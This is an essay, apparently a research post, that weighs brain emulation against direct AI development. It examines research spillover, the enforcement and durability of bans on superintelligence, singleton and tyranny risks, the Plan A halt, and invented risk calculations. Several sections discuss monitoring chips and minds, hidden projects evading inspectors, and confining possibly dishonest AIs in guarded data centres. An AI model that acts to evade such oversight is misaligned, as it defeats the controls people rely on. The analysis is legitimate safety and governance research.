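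Researchers under pressure would also be tempted to use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using small animals to learn how the structure of neurons determines their behaviour, then inferring the behaviour of neurons in larger brains from structure alone. The essay warns that training for performance is more likely to find something that works than to find what the human brain actually does. The resulting system might act like a person for 30 seconds, then become alien as its artificial learning rules took effect. AI companies would also learn from it how to turn a partial copy of a brain into a more capable machine.

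The essay also argues that keeping everything secret until the emulation is complete is unlikely to work, because the project would be large and last many years, and people would leave and ideas would leak out. Researchers couldn't avoid partial emulations by scanning blindly, because they would need small working models to test their methods, and anyone able to copy a whole human brain can copy a piece of its cortex.

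One commenter objected that a sensible project would begin with flies, mice and small primates, and claimed that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence however long it ran. The essay's author replied that somebody else could take the mouse cortex, multiply it and train it. The commenter then argued that even a superintelligence made from a chimpanzee would probably treat people better than one made by enlarging today's AI. He may be right about an intact chimpanzee mind, but that advantage would be lost if a company used the chimpanzee's cortex as one component of something else.

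The argument is persuasive about any programme that succeeds. If an emulated human would have abilities that AI companies lack, the programme must have put some of those abilities into a computer at some earlier point. The argument is less persuasive about any particular kind of research, and the author acknowledges in the comments that he is much less sure which kinds would help AI companies and how much.

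### Scanning, probes and the order of discoveries

Some supporters of emulation answer that researchers should improve brain scanning and leave neuron models alone. An emulation needs both, but scans reveal less about how brains learn. The commenter who distinguishes the steering groups from the cortex makes this case in detail, arguing that thousands of small studies have already examined the cortex, so a map of the entire brain would add little there that AI companies could use. The same map would reveal much more about the deep structures, where each group of neurons is different and few people have looked. It could help researchers understand compassion well enough to design something like it for an AI.

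He accepts that mapping carries some risk. He thinks the weight given to the harm of speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite", and that a project likely to teach people how to align AI is worth a small chance of helping to build it sooner. The essay's author suspects that many earlier researchers reasoned the same way and did more harm than good. He would also worry about a published map of an entire brain, because it might make partial emulations easier to build. They agree that a programme aimed at a complete human emulation would be harmful, so they disagree only about mapping by itself.

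Scanning first also has a practical weakness. The memo estimates that a one-year scan of a human brain would take around 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The scan destroys the brain, and without good neuron models nobody can be sure what to look for. One participant in the dialogue about uploading was about 70% confident that measuring the many kinds of protein in neurons' membranes would be an obstacle. If a scan missed the proteins that mattered, no later theory could recover them from that brain. Researchers can scan other brains, but the loss would be permanent for the person whose brain was scanned.

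Eth prefers nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to measure what happens inside neurons while the brain is alive. He thinks they should help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, because emulation will probably need them and neuromorphic AI probably won't. He admits that they would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with AI built from scratch, but argues that the same gain is more likely to change the order in a close race. As an invented example, suppose emulation is two years behind neuromorphic AI, which is fifteen years behind AI built from scratch. If probes cut three years from each gap, emulation would overtake neuromorphic AI, which would still be twelve years behind AI built from scratch.

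Probes that record how connections change in a living brain would reveal its learning rules, which researchers now struggle to measure and which would help neuromorphic AI more than any other part of the research. Eth's advice therefore conflicts with the advice to scan first. Probes would make a faithful emulation more likely, since a mind with the wrong learning rules would not stay faithful for long, but they would also give those rules to neuromorphic AI developers. Scanning would help those developers less, but it would leave the emulation unfinished.

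### What AI has gained from brains so far

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) examines eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer, including copying the robustness of animal vision, training AI further on brain recordings, and working out what rewards the brain responds to. It describes many of these proposals as embryonic, and much of the literature consists of blog posts and short presentations. The few successes it cites are neuroscience-inspired methods for looking inside networks and brain-inspired defences against images doctored to fool an AI. These gave AI developers useful ideas, but they are far from transplanting a piece of a brain into an AI.

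Mineault and colleagues also propose an alternative to copying either a whole person or whatever works. They want to replicate good traits, such as the ability to cooperate and to understand what others think, and leave out others, such as favouritism towards one's own group. If that were possible, an AI could escape the bottom of Eth's curve without being a faithful copy of anyone. But the traits would have to be separable, and the ability to understand what others think can also help someone deceive them. Mineault and colleagues present selective copying as a research programme and don't claim to have achieved it.

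At present, AI helps brain emulation research more than the research helps AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in mapping the brain's wiring, by simulating circuits and by finding patterns in the maps that indicate disease. Investors also seem to be putting serious money into AI that draws on brain research. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build AI modelled on the human brain, mainly to save power. Flourish says a graphics card in a data centre uses about 30 times more energy than a brain to process information. The reported $500 million is small beside the budgets of the large AI companies, but large for a field the size of brain emulation.

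Spillover from emulation research may no longer matter because AI built from scratch is so far ahead. One commenter on the essay against emulation research says that AI companies are "having zero problems producing capability increases anyway". If governments ban AI research, nobody will be allowed to use the spillover, and if they don't, the companies will reach superintelligence without it. The 2023 dialogue lists a similar doubt among its unanswered questions.

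This reply is mostly right for a world without a ban. The memo's author expects AI to reach human level within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. He cites estimates that put the first human emulation in the late 2040s, with very wide error bars. On these timelines, a partial brain model would arrive too late to make much difference. Such a model would matter if current methods stalled short of human ability because they couldn't do something brains do, such as learn quickly from little data.

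According to the essay, a pause in AI development would be hard to maintain if researchers kept finding powerful new algorithms, and emulation research would be an excellent way to find them. The essay regards emulation research as AI research under another name. According to the memo, emulation is also most likely to be worth funding under a worldwide moratorium on AI, because only then might it have time to mature. A government that stopped the AI companies but let the brain laboratories continue would give emulation its best chance, but it would also leave open the route to the kind of AI that Bostrom feared most.

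## Forbidding the work

An emulation civilization could avoid the second transition by forbidding the work that leads to it. Salamon and Shulman allow for this by naming a stable end to research as the one alternative to AGI. But the ban would have to cover everyone able to do the work, and emulations running at high speed would have to maintain it for a very long time.

### Permanent and conditional bans

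A permanent ban would forbid anyone from ever building superintelligence from scratch. A conditional ban would forbid it until some condition held, such as a proof that a particular design will do what its makers intend. A world that developed emulations first would go through one transition under a permanent ban and two under a conditional ban, though the second would happen later and probably more safely, which matters a great deal for the total risk.

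In practice, permanent and conditional bans can be hard to tell apart, because a later government can repeal a permanent ban and a conditional ban becomes permanent if nobody can satisfy the condition. Some campaigners against AI argue that no experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever. If they are right, requiring such proof would amount to a permanent ban. Others want a halt until there is a worldwide consensus to go ahead and people have democratically accepted whatever risk remains, which could take a decade or never happen. *Close the Gates* (2023) is harder to classify because it argues that humanity should choose not to build superhuman general-purpose AI, but adds that people can still decide to develop it later, carefully and "as a species", if some benefits turn out to require it.

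Lawmakers would also have to define what they were forbidding. If they banned only minds designed or trained from scratch, the chemist who upgrades herself until nothing from her scan is left might never break the law. If they banned every mind above a certain level of ability, emulations would give up far more, because they could not enhance themselves much either.

### Why emulations might want a ban

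The most direct reason for emulations to ban work on superintelligence is self-interest. In Hanson's scenario, an emulation's wages barely cover the cost of running it, so if a cheaper and more capable mind took its job, it would also lose the hardware it runs on. This is a reason for a permanent ban, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could displace emulations just as thoroughly as one that obeyed nobody.

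Salamon suggests that emulations might also be more cautious than people. They are potentially immortal, so they may take a longer view, and having already lived through one radical technological change, they may take the next one more seriously. Suppose that superintelligence would leave everyone with 1,000 years to live if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and that each individual cared only about their own expected lifespan. A biological person who expected to live 40 more years would accept any risk of death below 96%. An emulation that already expected to live 1,000 more years would refuse even a 1% risk.

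Long life is mainly a reason to wait, however, and someone with a thousand years ahead has time to wait until a condition is met. It gives no such reason to a copy that expects to be deleted at the end of the day, unless the copy cares about the future of its group.

Emulations would also lose less than people by doing without AI, since they would already be free from ageing and have plenty of good researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post defending a proposal to slow AI down, argues that biological people can't wait indefinitely for AI, which might protect them from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, collapsing fertility and failing politics. The longer the delay, the lower the risk from AI and the higher the accumulated risk from everything else, so at some point waiting becomes the more dangerous choice. The post puts that point decades away, "and not centuries".

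Some of these dangers look smaller for emulations, who can't catch a lung infection and can copy themselves if their numbers fall. But a nuclear war would still destroy their data centres, and fast researchers would invent new weapons sooner. If the right delay for emulations were thirty subjective years, it would take about eleven calendar days at 1,000 times human speed.

Emulations who understood all this might still disagree about what to do. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, the proposal from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, a commenter asked him why it left out enhancing human intelligence. He asked what would happen if genetically enhanced children raced to build superintelligence and got there faster because they were cleverer, and he noted that many people at the leading AI companies are already highly intelligent. The commenter replied that most enhanced people would probably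 want to stop the ones who raced. That may be true of emulations as well, but wanting to stop them would not be enough.

### What a ban needs

A ban holds only if someone notices violations, someone has the authority to act on them, and no one can finish the work unnoticed.

Chips are the easiest part of AI research to monitor, because few companies can design or make advanced ones and most of the chips sit in huge data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by Kokotajlo's team that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Chips would be just as easy to find in an emulation civilization, but finding them would do little to prove that anyone was building AI, because the inhabitants would be running on them. If one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 data-centre chips, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates, then every law-abiding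 emulation occupies enough hardware for a serious AI project. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, and even then they would miss some research. An emulated mathematician could work out a better learning algorithm in her head without running any program that an inspector could recognise as AI.

Somebody must also decide whether an ambiguous project counts as a violation and what to do about a country that won't stop. A conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, also requires someone to judge when the condition has been met, which means certifying that a superintelligence would be safe. These decisions don't require a world government. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes an arrangement in which each country regulates its own companies and the others verify the results. He compares it to the Second World War, when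 American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while their governments distrusted and spied on each other.

A ban on superintelligence would have to stop every defector, because one successful project might end it permanently. Most laws are less strict, and a country survives if a few people get away with fraud. Governments would also be tempted to break the ban. A commenter on *AI 2040* argued that fear of AI wouldn't remove the temptation, since two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and each would still gain an edge by secretly exceeding it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating.

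Shulman thinks emulations could trust one another's inspectors more than people can. Copies from each side would work as a joint team inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. They would send only short, public messages and be regularly reset to a saved state, so they couldn't carry a country's secrets home. Any member could raise the alarm on its own. A government might well admit such a team to places where it would never allow a foreign human.

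### How long a ban would last

Suppose a ban has a 0.1% chance of failing in each year that emulations experience. At 1,000 times human speed, they experience 1,000 years per calendar year, and the ban's chance of surviving all of them is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If the chance of failure were instead 1% per calendar year, the ban would have a 99% chance of surviving the year.

| Chance that the ban fails | Still in force after 1 calendar year | After 10 | After 100 |
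|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per subjective year, at 1,000 times human speed | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% per subjective year, at 5 times human speed | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% per calendar year | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The middle row uses the memo's limit for early emulations, so a ban might look very secure in the first years of an emulation civilization and then weaken as hardware improved. A hundred independent groups, each with one chance in 100,000 per subjective year, would add up to the 0.1%, so no single group need be alarming.

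The most accurate row depends on what causes the failure. Anything that consists of thinking and talking runs on subjective time. Emulations would have 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year to look for loopholes, invent algorithms, plan a coup, or persuade officials that the danger was exaggerated. A political movement could grow from one person's idea into a governing majority in a little over a month. Generations of officials who remembered why the ban existed could retire before a human visitor noticed any change.

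Enforcement can keep pace with the emulations only if other emulations do it. If a human inspector visited every week, the emulations would experience about 19 years between visits.

Chip-making runs much closer to calendar time, because factories have to be built and chemical processes take time. Robots and a rapidly doubling economy would speed this up, though not a thousandfold. Training a large network is also limited by the speed of the hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's team calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought the chips might wear out first, since most break after about five years of use.

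Fast researchers could shorten that decade by finding ways to build a dangerous AI with fewer chips, though by less if such discoveries require large experiments. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on computing power. If that is right, speed alone would help with only a small part of the problem.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether a secret project might rush to develop a brain-like design that needed far less computing. The person who replied said such sudden improvements have been rare, but would worry more if there were a reason to expect much greater effort to go into finding them under the plan. An emulation civilization would provide that reason, because it would have enormous numbers of researchers who could experiment on working copies of the most efficient general intelligence known.

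A conditional ban has to last only until its condition is met, so what matters is how much safety research gets done before the ban fails. If safety takes 300 subjective years of thought and the ban has a 0.1% chance of failing in each of them, the ban has a 74% chance of lasting long enough. The emulations' speed doesn't change that figure, because it speeds up the research and the failures equally. Speed helps if the danger comes instead from the slow expansion of chip production. If the ban has a 1% chance of failing per calendar year, emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would finish the 300 subjective years in 110 days, and the ban would have a more than 99% chance of lasting that long. Speed hurts if it speeds up the threats but not the research. If safety required three calendar years of training runs and the ban still had a 0.1% chance of failing in each subjective year,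 the chance of finishing in time would be about 5%.

A permanent ban must hold forever, so any constant yearly chance of failure will eventually end it. To last, its chance of failure must keep shrinking. If the chance were 0.1% per subjective year in the first subjective century and halved in each century after that, the ban would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever.

The chance could shrink over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the proposal, points out that AI could enforce such a deal only weakly at first but much better later, and that the deal would become more stable once lie detection worked well on people. Lie detection should be easier with emulations, since every simulated neuron can be inspected. But for the risk to keep halving every century, the enforcers' advantage over everyone else would have to keep growing forever.

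### The price of permanence

The surest way to make a ban permanent is to create a power that nobody can challenge, which would be a singleton or something very close to one. It would have to monitor every large computer, and because emulations run on computers, it would have to be able to inspect their minds.

Shulman warns that the incorruptible officials who could enforce a ban could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Tyrannies have usually ended because the dictator died, his heirs quarrelled, his officials lost faith or a foreign army arrived. An emulated dictator need not die, officials restarted from a file would never lose faith, and a singleton would have no foreign enemies. Salamon lists totalitarianism, like extinction, among the states a civilization could enter and never leave. A regime that claimed to be preventing the end of the world would also have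 an excuse for almost any search or arrest.

The enforcers would also be dangerous because they would probably know more than anyone else about how to build superintelligence, and nobody could inspect them. If their values drifted, or if they decided that only they could be trusted with superintelligence, the second transition would happen anyway, and a tyranny would control it.

Defenders of strict bans answer that the power to enforce them could be narrow. Governments ban private ownership of nuclear weapons without controlling what citizens read. Shulman's joint teams would also make it hard for any one member to misuse what it saw.

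They also argue that people who fear tyranny should fear superintelligence more. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo said that nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator, but superintelligence would be extremely good at everything, including domestic political struggles. Some supporters of a halt have drafted a full international agreement, which they admit would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more.

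Emulations might form a singleton anyway, to escape the competition that pushes them into risky alterations. Shulman adds that without one, rival colonists might spend nearly all the resources they reached in space on expanding faster, and leave almost nothing for lives worth living. If emulations are going to form a singleton for these reasons, a ban on superintelligence would take away little more of their freedom. They would have to form it before they dispersed into space, since afterwards no government could reach them all.

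The argument that the power could be narrow works as long as dangerous research needs equipment that inspectors can see. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this may not last, because chips and algorithms improve every year. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, anyone might be hiding enough hardware. The post expects modest measures to slow this down, but argues that stopping it entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic progress. A ban therefore has to become more intrusive the longer it lasts. A ban that ended after a decade or two might never require searching everybody's computers, but a permanent one almost certainly would, and for emulations this would mean searching one another's minds.

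### The halts people propose now

AI built from scratch is so far ahead of brain emulation that an emulation civilization would probably arise only if people had already halted AI. The emulations would inherit the knowledge of how to build it, because governments could shut down data centres and delete trained models, but the methods would remain in published papers and in the memories of many thousands of engineers. If the emulation project followed the advice to upload several AI safety researchers first, the earliest emulations would already have expertise in AI. Their ban would resemble a ban on chemical weapons, which chemists already know how to make, more than a ban on an undiscovered technology.

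The most detailed current proposal for a halt is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Planned Obsolescence describes it as basically an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly so that neither has to fear the other is racing ahead. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries first place their chips in monitored data centres. From the early 2030s they raise the permitted level of AI together, and in the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

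Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause and quotes Kokotajlo's remark that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely while the safety problem remains unsolved. The ban therefore depends on the problem being unsolved, and the group wants it solved. The group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

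They don't plan a longer halt mainly because agreements break down over time. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before Russia suspended participation in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026. It also cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

Other proposals are stricter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have governments first build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities worldwide. The Off Switch may eventually lead to a "Halt", a global moratorium. The AI Futures Project sketches a Plan S, which would stop AI development for more than 25 years. Kokotajlo calls it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

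A commenter suggested making a long halt more robust by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines needed to rebuild them. He estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild their industries and catch up, which would give them time to restore the agreement. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any.

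Brain emulation is almost absent from these plans, and several commenters on *AI 2040* asked why. One proposed that people upload someone wise instead of building superintelligence, run the emulation at high speed, and trust it to turn itself into something that would prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. This would be a permanent ban enforced by a singleton. Another commenter, who favours enhancing human intelligence, considered emulation much riskier than most other ways of enhancing it. Kokotajlo's answer was about enhancement in general. He sees it as one of several ways the world could be better prepared after a few decades, along with better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors, and he doubts that it matters as much as its supporters think.

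Emulations would have little to do under Plan A, because its expert-level AIs would fill the role that Bostrom and Salamon imagined for them, as a vast and fast workforce that solves the safety problem before anyone builds something smarter. Kokotajlo thinks a billion such AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve it in a few years if they were honest, whereas human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. Emulations might be easier to trust, but Plan A relies on confining its AIs to guarded data centres rather than on their good intentions. The AIs might also help neuroscientists complete an emulation before 2040, but by then it would add only one more expert, at great expense.

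A longer halt that stopped AI well below human level would give researchers more of the time they would need to develop emulations. If the halt began in 2030 and had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, roughly the record of the better nuclear treaties, it would have a 54% chance of lasting until 2050, about when the more optimistic estimates place the first human emulation.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers a different case, in which a moratorium begins after AI has reached human level and can help build an emulation in about twelve months. Its author asks how much it would help to finish sooner. If *h* is the moratorium's chance of collapsing each month, *T* is the number of months the work takes, and Δ is the number of months saved, the added chance of finishing in time is approximately

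Δ × h × e^(−hT)

Earlier funding would make little difference under a very stable moratorium, which would last long enough anyway, or a very unstable one, which would collapse before anyone could finish. It helps most when the moratorium lasts, on average, as long as the work. Even then, the 0.3 months that the author thinks $100 million would save add less than one percentage point to the chance of finishing in time. He also puts the chance of a world in which emulations are useful and governments agree on a moratorium at about 1%, the product of two rough guesses of 10%.

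If emulations did emerge behind such a halt, they could not maintain it by scrapping the world's chips, because they would live on those chips. Plan A has a similar problem. It would have the countries destroy the data centres built since the deal began, because if the deal broke down after years of chip production, the race would otherwise resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. In an emulation civilization, those data centres would contain most of the population.

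## Whether these routes change the case for emulation first

An emulation civilization that never builds superintelligence from scratch could still end badly. Deciding whether emulation should come first therefore requires comparing the total risk across every path the civilization might take with the risk of going straight to AI.

### Adding up the risk

Let *e* be the chance that the first transition ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. If the world gets through it, the emulation civilization eventually takes one of several routes. Each route has a probability *p* and a risk *r*, the chance of catastrophe if the civilization takes it. The total risk of emulation first is

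R = e + (1 − e) × Σ(p × r)

where Σ means adding up p × r over all the routes, whose probabilities sum to 1. If *a* is the risk of building de novo AI directly, emulation first is safer only when R is below *a*.

Nobody knows these quantities. In this invented example, going straight to AI carries a risk of 0.30 and the first transition carries a risk of 0.05.

| What the emulation civilization does | Probability *p* | Risk *r* | p × r |
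|---|---|---|---|
| Builds de novo AI | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Enhances itself into superintelligence | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Builds neuromorphic AI | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.070 |
| Keeps a lasting ban | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.205, so R is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.205, or about 0.245. Emulation first is therefore less risky by more than five percentage points, but the routes that avoid de novo AI don't contribute to that advantage. If emulations were certain to build de novo AI, R would be slightly lower, at 0.24. The other three routes have an average risk of about 0.21, so together they are no safer than the route they replace.

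Now suppose that neuromorphic AI turns out to be easier than expected, and 0.2 of the probability shifts to it from de novo AI. This halves the probability of de novo AI, but R rises to about 0.27. Someone who tracked only the chance of a second transition to de novo AI would wrongly conclude that the world had become safer.

The advantage in this example comes mostly from the assumption that emulations would build de novo AI at a risk of 0.20, while biological people would do so at a risk of 0.30.

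### Why emulations might build AI more safely

If every path led to de novo AI, emulation first would break even in this example when the risk from emulations building it was about 0.26, only about an eighth lower than the risk from biological people building it. If the first transition were more dangerous, with *e* at 0.15, emulations would have to cut the risk by about two-fifths, to below about 0.18.

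Eth expects some reduction for several reasons. People could choose whom to upload, and he thinks more of them would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially while the technology is new and the public is arguing about who should go first. Unethical people might be able to get themselves uploaded, but he expects the early emulations to be more ethical on average than the general population. Psychologists and psychiatrists also have some experience of spotting antisocial tendencies in human minds, while nobody has comparable experience with minds designed from scratch. If a bad candidate got through, Eth thinks people could probably stop it, since the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none of them has taken over.

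He also draws on *The Age of Em*, where Hanson forecasts that typical emulations will be smarter, more patient, more rational and less prone to mistakes than most people today. These traits would be useful for checking whether an AI design is safe. On weaker evidence, Hanson also expects emulations to be more law-abiding, better at coordinating and more inclined to prepare for large disasters, which would help a society agree not to build an AI it couldn't control.

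Emulations could also help safety research. Some methods of giving an AI human values are limited by how much people can be observed and how much feedback they can give. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation could provide about four years of full-time feedback in one eight-hour day. Another proposal is to connect an AI to a human nervous system, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. Connecting it to a simulated brain would be much easier, and a fast emulation might keep up with an AI that is far too fast for a biological person.

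Salamon puts more weight on time. The lead of 4,000 subjective years she describes would remove much of the pressure to drop safety work to finish first. She also thinks engineers could prepare more of the safety measures in advance, because they know roughly what a human mind is like before emulating one. They could repeatedly start an emulation from the same saved state, learn how it behaves in many situations, and then place it in a narrow role where its conduct is predictable. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates could be watched at any time, and admits that it is dystopian and that moral objections might prevent it.

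Eth argues that if a team of such capable emulations couldn't build a safe AI, biological people would be even less likely to manage it. This seems right if both groups have the same time and face the same pressures, but they might not.

### How the advantage could disappear

The 4,000 years depend on emulations running a thousand times faster than people, and early ones probably wouldn't. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* analyses a simulation that updates its neurons 10,000 times for each second the emulation experiences. All its chips must synchronise before the next update. At human speed, each update can take 100 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds, and the calculation takes about 11. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10, less than the calculation needs. At a thousand times, they would have a tenth of a microsecond,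 but sending a message across the network and back takes about one microsecond.

A four-year lead at five times human speed is 20 subjective years. That would still be useful, but by the memo's central estimate, 1% of the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 would run only about 20 emulations. Even if they worked around the clock for four years, a few hundred biological researchers working normal hours could match them at far lower cost. Better hardware or a simpler brain model could eventually restore Salamon's figure, but by then the leading project might have used up its four-year lead.

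The memo also gives reasons to doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can see a good deal of what happens inside a language model, and they will have put much more effort into designing and testing it than an emulation. An imperfect copy might be "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy would be a person in circumstances no one has ever faced. Some supporters of emulation reply that a copy that works at all should have roughly the original's motives, so its makers would have less opportunity to trade safety for speed than AI developers do. The evidence that brain damage and drugs can change character while leaving ability intact makes this hard to believe.

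Eth concedes that selection for profit would probably overwhelm selection for ethics once emulations become cheaper than human workers. Employers would still choose copies that are patient and make few mistakes, because those traits are profitable. They would have no reason to choose a copy that refuses to work on a lucrative but dangerous project. So emulations would keep the traits on Eth's list that make them good at building AI, but could lose many of those that make them careful about whether to build it. He also expects a tighter race, which would use up their extra time. If hurried emulations built de novo AI at the same risk as biological people, R in the example would rise from 0.245 to about 0.28. If their risk were 0.35, R would exceed 0.30, and emulation first would be the worse option.

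Speed alone doesn't favour caution, since fast emulations would also find dangerous methods sooner. Their economy would grow so quickly that it could spend more on AI than ours does, even if AI received a smaller share of it. Some advocates of emulation therefore hope for a singleton that could hold AI back while researchers worked on safety. They argue that this matters most if making an AI safe is much harder than making one that works, but relying on a singleton would bring all the dangers of having one.

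The 0.30 might also be the wrong figure to compare against. If emulation came first because governments had held AI back, biological researchers could have used that time to work on safety. Kokotajlo's guess of a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A suggests how much difference this could make. If *a* were 0.15, emulations would have to build AI at a risk below about 0.105 to break even, assuming the same small risk in the first transition. Eth compares emulations with biological people building AI now, but biological people might have become much better at it by the time emulations existed.

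### Whether each route lowers the risk or moves it

A route lowers total risk only if all its dangerous steps together carry less risk than whatever the civilization would have done otherwise. Making one step safer doesn't lower the total if it adds as much risk to another.

The table has no row for emulations that stay competitive with engineered software, because keeping their jobs doesn't determine what they eventually build. Staying competitive reduces R only if they use the extra time to make a later step safer. A longer emulation era also means longer exposure to war and other disasters. *Superintelligence 27* presents Kenzi Amodei's argument that people may underrate these dangers. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of a civilization that has spread through space, so at least one step between a star's formation and such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that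 step still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a hostile AI that spreads through space, because such an AI would be visible too. Some other disaster would then be more likely than it looks. But the hard step may be the origin of life, which is behind us, and in that case the lack of visible civilizations is little evidence of how long emulations could safely wait.

Enhancement can pass the test, depending on what the enhanced emulations do afterwards. The 0.15 in the table could consist of a 0.10 chance that the altered minds lose the values that made them trustworthy, followed by an even chance that those who kept them build de novo AI anyway. If their greater ability lets them build it at a risk of 0.12, the total is about 0.15. If they were certain to build it, the total would be about 0.21, roughly the same as for emulations that had never enhanced themselves, because the risk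 of enhancement would cancel the benefit of having more capable builders. The route is therefore safer only to the extent that enhanced emulations don't build de novo AI, and those who fall behind would have strong reasons to build it.

If neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous kind, as is usually thought, it fails the test, because any probability that shifts to it from de novo AI raises R. Eth argues that emulations would make neuromorphic AI safer than biological people would, for the same reasons that they would make de novo AI safer. That is a reason to want emulations before anyone builds neuromorphic AI, but not a reason for emulations to build it.

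A lasting ban has the lowest risk in the table, and most of that risk comes from the tyranny that might enforce it. If a ban instead collapses after a subjective century, its probability counts toward the other routes, which may be safer by then if researchers used the century well. In the example, doubling the chance of a lasting ban, at the expense of de novo AI, would lower R by about one percentage point. Cutting the risk of de novo AI by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15, would lower R by about two. A temporary ban that allowed good safety research could therefore reduce risk more than a higher chance of a lasting ban would.

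### Getting as far as emulation

All these totals assume that emulations arrive. If work on emulation leads to brain-like AI first, there will be no emulations to develop superintelligence carefully. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of this, and that such an AI, arriving early and before people are prepared, carries a risk of 0.5. The total risk becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.245, or about 0.32, which is worse than going straight to AI. Emulation first stops being worthwhile once the chance of spillover passes about 0.22.

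An emulation programme could also simply be too slow, in which case de novo AI arrives as it would have anyway, at risk *a*. Let *w* be the chance that emulations arrive first because of the programme, *s* the chance that it produces brain-like AI first, and *b* the risk of that AI. The programme lowers total risk only if

w × (a − R) > s × (b − a)

With the invented numbers, success would bring a gain of about 0.055 and spillover a loss of 0.20. The programme would therefore do more good than harm only if it were more than 3.6 times as likely to deliver emulations in time as to deliver brain-like AI early. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* claims in effect that early brain-like AI is the more likely result, since a serious project is much more likely to get partway than to finish.

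The essay allows an exception if a company such as Flourish has already worked out the brain's learning algorithms but has not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and racing to finish one might make sense. In the formula, *s* would be close to zero because the damage would already have happened, and the risk of doing nothing would be higher than before.

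Both chances are tiny for projects of a size likely to be funded soon. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring forward human-level AI by only about a day. Multiplying its guesses about a moratorium, the usefulness of emulations and the time saved gives a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million. This generously assumes that having emulations in time, in a world where they were useful, would cut the risk by ten percentage points. A much larger programme would be more likely to succeed, but it would also produce more knowledge that could leak.

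### What a single number leaves out

R treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this can lead to bad decisions. In its example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce that risk from 1% to zero, but it would also make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilization lasted, by reducing cultural and moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If an ordinary future scores 100, the expected score is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet someone who considered only the risk of extinction would choose the government. A ban on superintelligence enforced by a singleton involves the same trade-off between reducing risk and preserving the value of the future.

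The paper divides the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K the average value of the futures that avoid it, and the subscripts *x* and *b* stand for the action and for a baseline. The difference in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the effect of changing the risk, and the part after it is the effect of changing how good survival is. Suppose direct AI has a 0.70 chance of avoiding catastrophe and its surviving futures score 100 on average, while emulation first has a chance of about 0.755. If the surviving futures under emulation first average only 90, it gains 5.5 points from lower risk but loses about 7.5 from worse outcomes, leaving it about 2 points behind. Its advantage disappears once those futures are more than about 7% worse. The correction could also favour emulations, if minds descended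 from people would build a world that people value more than the one a merely harmless AI would build.

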